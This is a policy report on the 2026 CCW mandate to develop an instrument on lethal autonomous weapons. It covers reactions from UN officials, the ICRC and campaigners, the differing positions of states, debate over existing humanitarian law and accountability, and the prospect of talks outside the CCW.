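Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October to support a call for negotiations. That is more states than belong to the CCW, because all UN members can vote in the committee. The vote shows broad political support, but it cannot override an objection in the CCW talks in Geneva.

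Campaigners criticized the deal more harshly. Van Rooijen called the mandate watered down and warned that delay puts civilians at risk. One campaigner told NPR that the deal was a "nothing burger". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had agreed only to discuss the subject for a fourteenth year in a row, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian.

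Opponents of binding rules also made concessions. The United States accepted two years instead of five and did not secure a promise that the result would be voluntary. In September Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, but the group now has to produce an instrument. Diplomats told The Guardian that American delegates had sought consensus, but that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

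Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand. According to IBTimes UK, NPR listed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, lists both countries, along with Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, among those that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that China was open to a new protocol. The lists may differ partly because a government can support starting talks and still prefer a voluntary result.

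The ICRC itself bases control over effects on existing law, which supports the claim that existing IHL is sufficient. But governments that all accept this law still disagree about whether a commander needs to be able to act after launch and whether one determination can cover a month of attacks. More detailed rules could settle such disagreements. Making the September text binding would settle them only partly, because it was written to accommodate several readings and the measures debated that week set no maximum area or time. How specific the rules are therefore matters as much as whether they are binding. A precise voluntary standard could guide engineers better than a vague treaty, although states could ignore the standard without breaking the law.

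A commander who recklessly gives up control of a weapon can be blamed for doing so, and a state can be responsible for an attack that nobody supervised. Campaigners therefore sometimes overstate the case for a treaty by arguing that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, as Stop Killer Robots did in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The claim is right about operators, because it would be unfair to blame them for strikes they could not judge or stop. Preventing harm to civilians is a stronger reason for new rules than finding somebody to blame after an attack.

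Any party can still block the instrument in 2028 or prevent it from being binding. Observers quoted by Reuters therefore suggested considering negotiations outside the CCW, which is how governments agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russia's or America's consent and could contain firmer limits. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva would have little reason to join.
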